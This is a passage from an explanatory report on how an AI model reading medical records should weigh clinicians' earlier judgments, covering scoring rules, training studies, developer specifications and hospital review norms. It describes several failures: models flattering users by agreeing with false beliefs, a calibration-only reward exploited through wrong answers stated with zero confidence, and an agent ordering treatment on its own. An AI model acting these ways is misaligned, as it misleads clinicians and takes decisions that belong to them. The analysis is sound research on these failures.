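A reward for accuracy can't distinguish combining from copying in this example. The squared error can, because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared error is

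p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's stated probability, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A copier that outputs 80% is overconfident when its own reading disagrees with the note and underconfident when the two agree.

Calibration alone wouldn't identify the best strategy either. A model that copies the note and is always 80% confident is perfectly calibrated because it is right 80% of the time, and so is a model that ignores the note and is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence. Combining the note with the model's own judgment gives a lower squared error because squared error also depends on how well a model separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

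The advantage over copying is small compared with the effects of luck, so a developer comparing the two strategies on the same cases would need about 165 cases for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. The model's accuracy is also more useful when its confidence varies. If the model is right 85% of the time on half the cases and 55% on the other half, it should keep its own answer on the easier cases and follow the note on the harder ones. It would then be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 80% if it always copied the note.

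### Teaching models when to give way

Developers could reduce excessive agreement by penalising it. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop RLHF from making a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before, but they didn't test it in training. In the example with two scores, the penalty is d, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. This would only return the model to its earlier rate of agreement, and Yao and colleagues' base models already followed wrong claims. If the developer applied the penalty to every belief instead of only false ones, it would also teach the model to contradict doctors who were right.

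*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes an early attempt to train models to do both. The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it was correct or led to more correct answers later in the debate. They then trained other models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, balancing cases where the model should change its answer with cases where it should keep it.

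The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The middle columns come from a test with equal numbers of right and wrong arguments, and the last column comes from a separate test with only misinformation.

| Training | Right after a wrong argument | Right after a correct argument | Overall | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 85.8% |
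| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22.7% |

The model trained only to resist has the best result in the last column, but it almost never accepted a correct argument, and some versions of it stopped answering questions altogether.

After the balanced training, whether the smaller Llama 3.1 8B switched answers depended mainly on the plausibility it already assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. This works for trivia, where a model can often identify a right answer that it failed to produce. It would work less well for medical notes if a nurse had seen something that made an otherwise unlikely diagnosis correct.

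Later work has tried to teach models to use the reliability of the source. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) first trained a small Qwen model to resist bare pressure and accept reasoned testimony, regardless of whether the source was reliable. Changing the balance between these two goals only made the model more or less stubborn. At one extreme, it never followed a reliable source and rejected a worthless one 85% of the time. At the other, it followed the reliable source 97% of the time and never rejected the worthless one. Before this training, the model had been better at telling them apart, following the reliable source 67% of the time and rejecting the worthless one 52% of the time.

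They then created cases in which a source contradicts the model and states its own accuracy. As with the adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A source that is right 75% of the time should change an answer the model holds with 70% confidence, but not one it holds with 80% confidence. The model can't succeed by memorising which sources to trust, because the same source can be worth following in one case and not in another.

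The researchers trained the model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. It then made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 64% before training and 72% when they explained the rule in the prompt instead. Training it to imitate only the better replies gave 50%. The trained model still kept its own answer somewhat too often, typically switching only when a source was about 10 points more reliable than the rule's threshold. A Llama model also kept its answer too often after the researchers trained it on too many cases in which keeping it was correct.

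The training also made the model easier to fool with false claims about reliability. When an independent audit contradicted a source's claims about its own accuracy, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A model like this might trust a doctor who writes "I'm always right about these" over the hospital's records. Yang and Yeung suggest adding such conflicts to the training.

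Calibrated deference also requires the model to adjust its confidence correctly, not just to make the right decision about whether to switch answers. If the model is 80% confident and a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 57%.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner

Another approach is to train a model on the answers of a program that follows Bayes' rule, including the answers that turn out to be wrong. Qiu and colleagues developed this method using a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The assistant has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

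*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of the model Gemma 2 9B from that project. One had learned from the ideal program's recommendations and the other from the flights users actually preferred. On new cases, the first matched the ideal program's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. The untrained model did little better than the 33% expected by chance.

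A model learns more from a teacher's best guesses than from the true answers because the true answers partly reflect luck. In the example with the note, the note is wrong in 14 of the 38 disagreements. Each of those cases, taken alone, teaches the model to distrust the note, even though following it was the right decision. An ideal program would favour the note every time and could also supply the 63% probability that the note is right, which would teach the model more consistently.

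The two Gemma models also made different mistakes. When the one trained on the ideal program was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. The other model gave them 48% and 26%. The first model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the program's (0.61 compared with 0.30).

This evidence is promising, but inferring someone's taste in flights is different from judging how reliable a nurse is. The flight program had an exact description of how users chose, whereas a hospital would have to estimate how often each kind of author is right and how much of the author's evidence the model already has. If the program treated the nurse's note and the blood results as independent when the nurse had read those results, it would train the model to count the results twice. It is also unclear when imitation is enough, since it worked for flights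 but failed in Yang and Yeung's experiment.

### Rewarding well-calibrated confidence

Developers can also build a proper scoring rule into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and its confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. For the strategies in the table above, the expected reward would be 0.657 for combining, 0.64 for copying and 0.49 for ignoring the note.

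They tested the method on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. With an ordinary reward for accuracy, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is the average gap between its confidence and the share of answers it got right at that level of confidence. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03. The squared error also fell, from 0.37 to 0.21, so the model hadn't just learned to state its average accuracy every time.

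The improvement transferred only partly to other tasks. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one, which is still large. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a reward based only on squared error lowered a similar model's calibration error from 42.0% to 15.7% on the kinds of questions used in training. On arithmetic problems not used in training, the error rose from 32.2% to 33.3%. A model that learns to weigh notes at one hospital may likewise need retraining for another. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

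Rewarding a model only for calibration can make it well calibrated but almost always wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a Qwen model trained on mathematics problems with the squared error as its only reward. Its calibration error fell to 0.006, but it got only 0.13% of the problems right. A model can earn a perfect score under this reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

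Damani and colleagues avoid this by also rewarding correct answers. They prove that a model then earns the highest expected reward by giving the most likely answer with an honest probability. For a chart, the developer could instead ask for the probability of a specific diagnosis, such as a clot, so that the model can't improve its score by choosing an easier question. None of these experiments included a person's earlier opinion, so we don't yet know whether the reward would teach a model to weigh one correctly.

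### Combining the judgments outside the model

A separate program can also combine a person's judgment with the model's without changing the model. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) did this for photographs. In one case, a person labelled a bear as a dog, while the classifier gave "bear" a probability of 86%. The program first reduced that to 78% because the classifier tended to be overconfident. It then accounted for how often people confuse the two animals and arrived at 74% for "bear".

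On one set of images, the person was wrong 4.62% of the time and the classifier 6.10%, but the combination was wrong 2.85% of the time. The program could estimate its settings from as few as ten images with known labels because it started from reasonable assumptions about how accurate people are. Alur and colleagues used a similar idea in later forecasting experiments when they fitted separate weights for a market price and an AI system.

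This approach can't teach a model blanket resistance, because it doesn't retrain the model. It can still give human judgments too little weight if the program underestimates how accurate people are. Ten labelled cases may be enough to estimate accuracy on common objects in photographs, but they would show very little about how often a nurse misses a rare disease. The program also receives only the label, so it gives "likely heart failure" the same weight whether the nurse glanced at the patient from the doorway or examined both legs.

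## What an assistant should do when it disagrees with the record

An AI can defer to a person in belief, by letting their judgment change its view of what is true, or in decision, by letting them settle what happens next. An AI that reads the opening chart can conclude that a clot is twice as likely as heart failure, tell the doctor so, and leave the treatment to the doctor. An AI agent that accepts the nurse's diagnosis without question and orders furosemide on its own defers too much in belief and too little in decision.

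The calculations in earlier sections use Bayes' rule only to work out what the AI should believe. They don't determine who may order a scan, however confident the AI becomes. A doctor's authority over the treatment also doesn't make the doctor's diagnosis more probable.

If the doctor asks for a discharge letter that takes heart failure as confirmed, the AI can write it as asked and mention separately that the low BNP doesn't fit. Putting its own diagnosis in the letter would take over the doctor's decision, while keeping quiet about the BNP would hide a doubt the doctor may want to hear.

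### What the developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to voice disagreement and then respect the user's decision. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to act like a good professional, who points out when a course of action seems mistaken but leaves the final decision to the person they work for. They want Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so it can contradict a diagnosis gently but can't pretend to agree with it.

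OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may push back while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the recommended reply is that the scientific consensus disagrees but the assistant isn't there to persuade anyone.

OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. In the new text, it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model can instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear.

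OpenAI's 2025 rule that quoted text and attachments "have no authority by default" resembles Anthropic's rule. Both rules govern commands in such text, not its use as evidence. The 2026 version adds sensible advice for using background material, such as a note that someone has copied five times. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it instructs the model not to "use or mention context merely because it is available", and to consider whether the material might be out of date or easy to misread.

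Neither company appears to explain how much weight a professional's written conclusion deserves, or to ask its models to read the evidence before the conclusion. The closest rule in OpenAI's 2025 text is about flattery. On objective questions, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model shouldn't change its stance "solely to agree with the user". Read strictly, the first part would stop a model from adjusting its answer towards a doctor's stated opinion at all. The word "solely" allows an adjustment made because the opinion is evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say how large it should be.

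Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One such case is when a nurse may know something the chart leaves out. For these cases, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* relies on "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

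### Whether to speak up

There is a strong case for staying quiet by default. The nurse saw the patient, and the clinicians, unlike the AI, will have to answer for a mistake. False alarms also use up attention. Suppose a hospital's AI checks 1,000 charts in the background, 20 of which contain a seriously wrong diagnosis. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, it correctly questions 17 of those 20 charts and wrongly questions 147 of the other 980, so about nine in ten of its comments are mistaken. If each comment takes two minutes to deal with, doctors spend five and a half hours finding 17 errors, and they may well stop reading the comments before they find them all.

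The case for voicing disagreement is that an AI that only repeats the record can't catch a mistake in it. A doctor can dismiss an unhelpful comment in seconds but can't consider one that the AI withheld. Silence can also mislead. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec classifies deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission.

In the opening case the doctor has asked the question, so an honest answer interrupts nobody. For background checks, the choice depends mostly on the stakes. A comment is worth making when

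p × q × H > c

An AI that disagrees with the record should speak up when the probability that the record is wrong, times the chance that a comment would prevent the harm, times the size of the harm, is greater than the burden of reading the comment and following it up. Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of preventing the harm. If the harm is 10 times as large as the burden, the AI should speak up when the record has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the harm is 1,000 times as large, the threshold is 0.2%. A missed lung clot can kill, so the AI should mention a possible clot even when it considers heart failure more likely. It can put a doubtful date for an old appendix operation at the end of a list or leave it out.

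An AI that applied the 0.2% threshold to every dangerous disease would comment on almost every chart, and each extra comment makes doctors less likely to read the next one. The penalty c for commenting therefore can't be a fixed number. A hospital might limit the AI to its few most valuable comments per shift.

How far the AI should go beyond commenting depends on how easily the action can be undone. A doctor can ignore a comment, and a scan takes some time and exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye. A clot-dissolving drug given three weeks after a hip replacement could cause bleeding that nobody can undo. If the odds of a clot are 2 to 1, the AI is wrong about one time in three, so the drug should wait for the scan unless the doctor judges that the patient is too unstable to wait.

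OpenAI's new text has a similar example, described by KIberblick, of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. A payment to the wrong account is hard to recover, and asking takes little effort. In a hospital, an agent could reasonably draft the scan request for a doctor to sign, but it should ask before cancelling the furosemide that another doctor ordered.

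### Three replies to the same chart

Suppose the doctor pastes in the opening chart and asks for the most likely diagnosis. A good reply might read:

> The triage nurse recorded likely heart failure, which is reasonable given the history. From the results, I think a pulmonary embolism is more likely, by roughly two to one. The main reason is the low BNP, which would be unusual if heart failure were causing oxygen levels this low, although obesity can lower BNP. The hip replacement three weeks ago also raises the risk of a clot. The D-dimer is high, but it often is after surgery, so I gave it less weight. A CT scan of the lung arteries would settle whether there is a clot, and might show fluid or an infection instead. I suggest doing it urgently if contrast dye is safe for this patient. I could see the nurse's note when I assessed the results. If either of you has seen swelling in both legs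 or raised neck veins, heart failure becomes more likely.

The reply focuses on the BNP because breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen fit both diagnoses. It also lists the observations that would change the answer, so the doctor has a reason to ask the nurse about them.

Giving odds departs from OpenAI's 2025 default, which was to express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to give percentages only when asked. A hospital should probably ask for percentages, because it can't check how well calibrated a phrase like "I think" is.

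An echoing reply might read:

> This presentation is consistent with worsening heart failure, given the long history, breathlessness and low oxygen. Consider furosemide and a chest X-ray.

Each statement is defensible, so the doctor has little reason to be suspicious. But the reply uses only findings that fit both diagnoses and leaves out the BNP, which is the best reason to doubt the nurse.

A dismissive reply might read:

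> The triage impression is wrong. This is a pulmonary embolism. Stop treating for heart failure and start a blood thinner.

This answer is more likely to be right than the echo, but it presents odds of 2 to 1 as a certainty and gives no reason that the doctor could check. It also chooses the treatment and doesn't allow for anything the nurse saw. OpenAI's 2025 text ranks a confident wrong answer below both a hedged wrong answer and no answer. It also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, so a model can't do well by hedging everything.

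Suppose the doctor then examines the patient and reports that both legs are swollen and the neck veins are raised. If those findings are three times as likely with worsening heart failure as with a clot, the odds of a clot fall from 2:1 to 2:3, a probability of 40%. The AI should tell the doctor that it now favours heart failure but still recommends the scan, because a 40% chance of a clot is far too high to leave unchecked.

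If the doctor only answers, "No, it's heart failure," the AI has learned less. Some models abandon a correct answer at this point. It would be better to ask what the doctor has seen. If the doctor gives no reason and wants to go ahead, the AI can state its remaining doubt once and help with the plan. It should raise the doubt again if something changes, such as a further drop in oxygen.

### Saying whether the AI had seen the earlier opinion

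An AI that agrees with a note should tell the doctor whether it read the note before forming its own view. Agreement makes the diagnosis more likely only if the AI reached it independently, and the doctor can't tell that from the words "I agree." Doctors are easily reassured even by agreement that isn't independent, like the pathologists who became more confident after agreeing with diagnoses they had already seen.

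Disclosing that the AI has read a note is also useful when the AI disagrees with it. If a model usually follows notes but departs from one it has read, it has probably found strong evidence against that note. Its disagreement may therefore be more informative than the same conclusion reached without seeing the note.

Under OpenAI's new rules, as KIberblick describes them, a model should give full and correct answers to questions about how it used context. But a busy doctor may never ask, so the model should include this information in its reply. The hospital's software is a more reliable source, because its logs show whether the note was in the model's input. The model can't reliably report how much the note influenced it.

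### How radiology and pathology services handle disagreements

OpenAI wants its models to follow relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Radiology and pathology have well-established norms for disagreements between readers.

If a consultant radiologist's final report differs from a trainee's overnight draft in a way that could change treatment, the consultant normally phones the treating team and records the call. If the earlier report was already final, the consultant adds a dated addendum and leaves the original text in place. Similarly, under US federal rules, a laboratory (including a pathology laboratory) that finds an error in a result it has reported must promptly tell the person who ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both. Anyone who reviews the case later can see what the treating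 doctor knew at each point.

Services also grade disagreements so that staff can learn from them. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme, a radiologist who reads a new scan also scores the earlier report on the previous one. A 1 means agreement, a 2 means an understandable miss, and a 3 means a miss that a radiologist should usually avoid. A letter added to a 2 or a 3 shows whether the difference is likely to matter clinically. For an AI deciding whether to speak up, this letter matters more than the number, which grades how serious the mistake was. But the reviewer can usually see the earlier report, so the programme may record more agreement than independent readings would.

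British hospitals discuss discrepancies at regular learning meetings, and the 100 cases in the neuroradiology audit of trainees' drafts came from such meetings. Since staff choose which cases to bring, the meetings are good for teaching but can't show how common errors are.

A hospital could record an AI's disagreements in much the same way. It would store the AI's interpretation next to the nurse's entry, with the time, the material the AI had seen, the doctor's decision and the eventual diagnosis. The AI's comment should be labeled as the AI's wherever it appears in the chart. Otherwise, the next clinician or model to read "possible pulmonary embolism" may treat it as a doctor's opinion and copy it into later notes.

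Over time, these records would show how often the nurses and the AI had each been right, which charts do not show. The hospital would have to include cases where they agreed, because a log of disagreements alone would leave out the mistakes they share.
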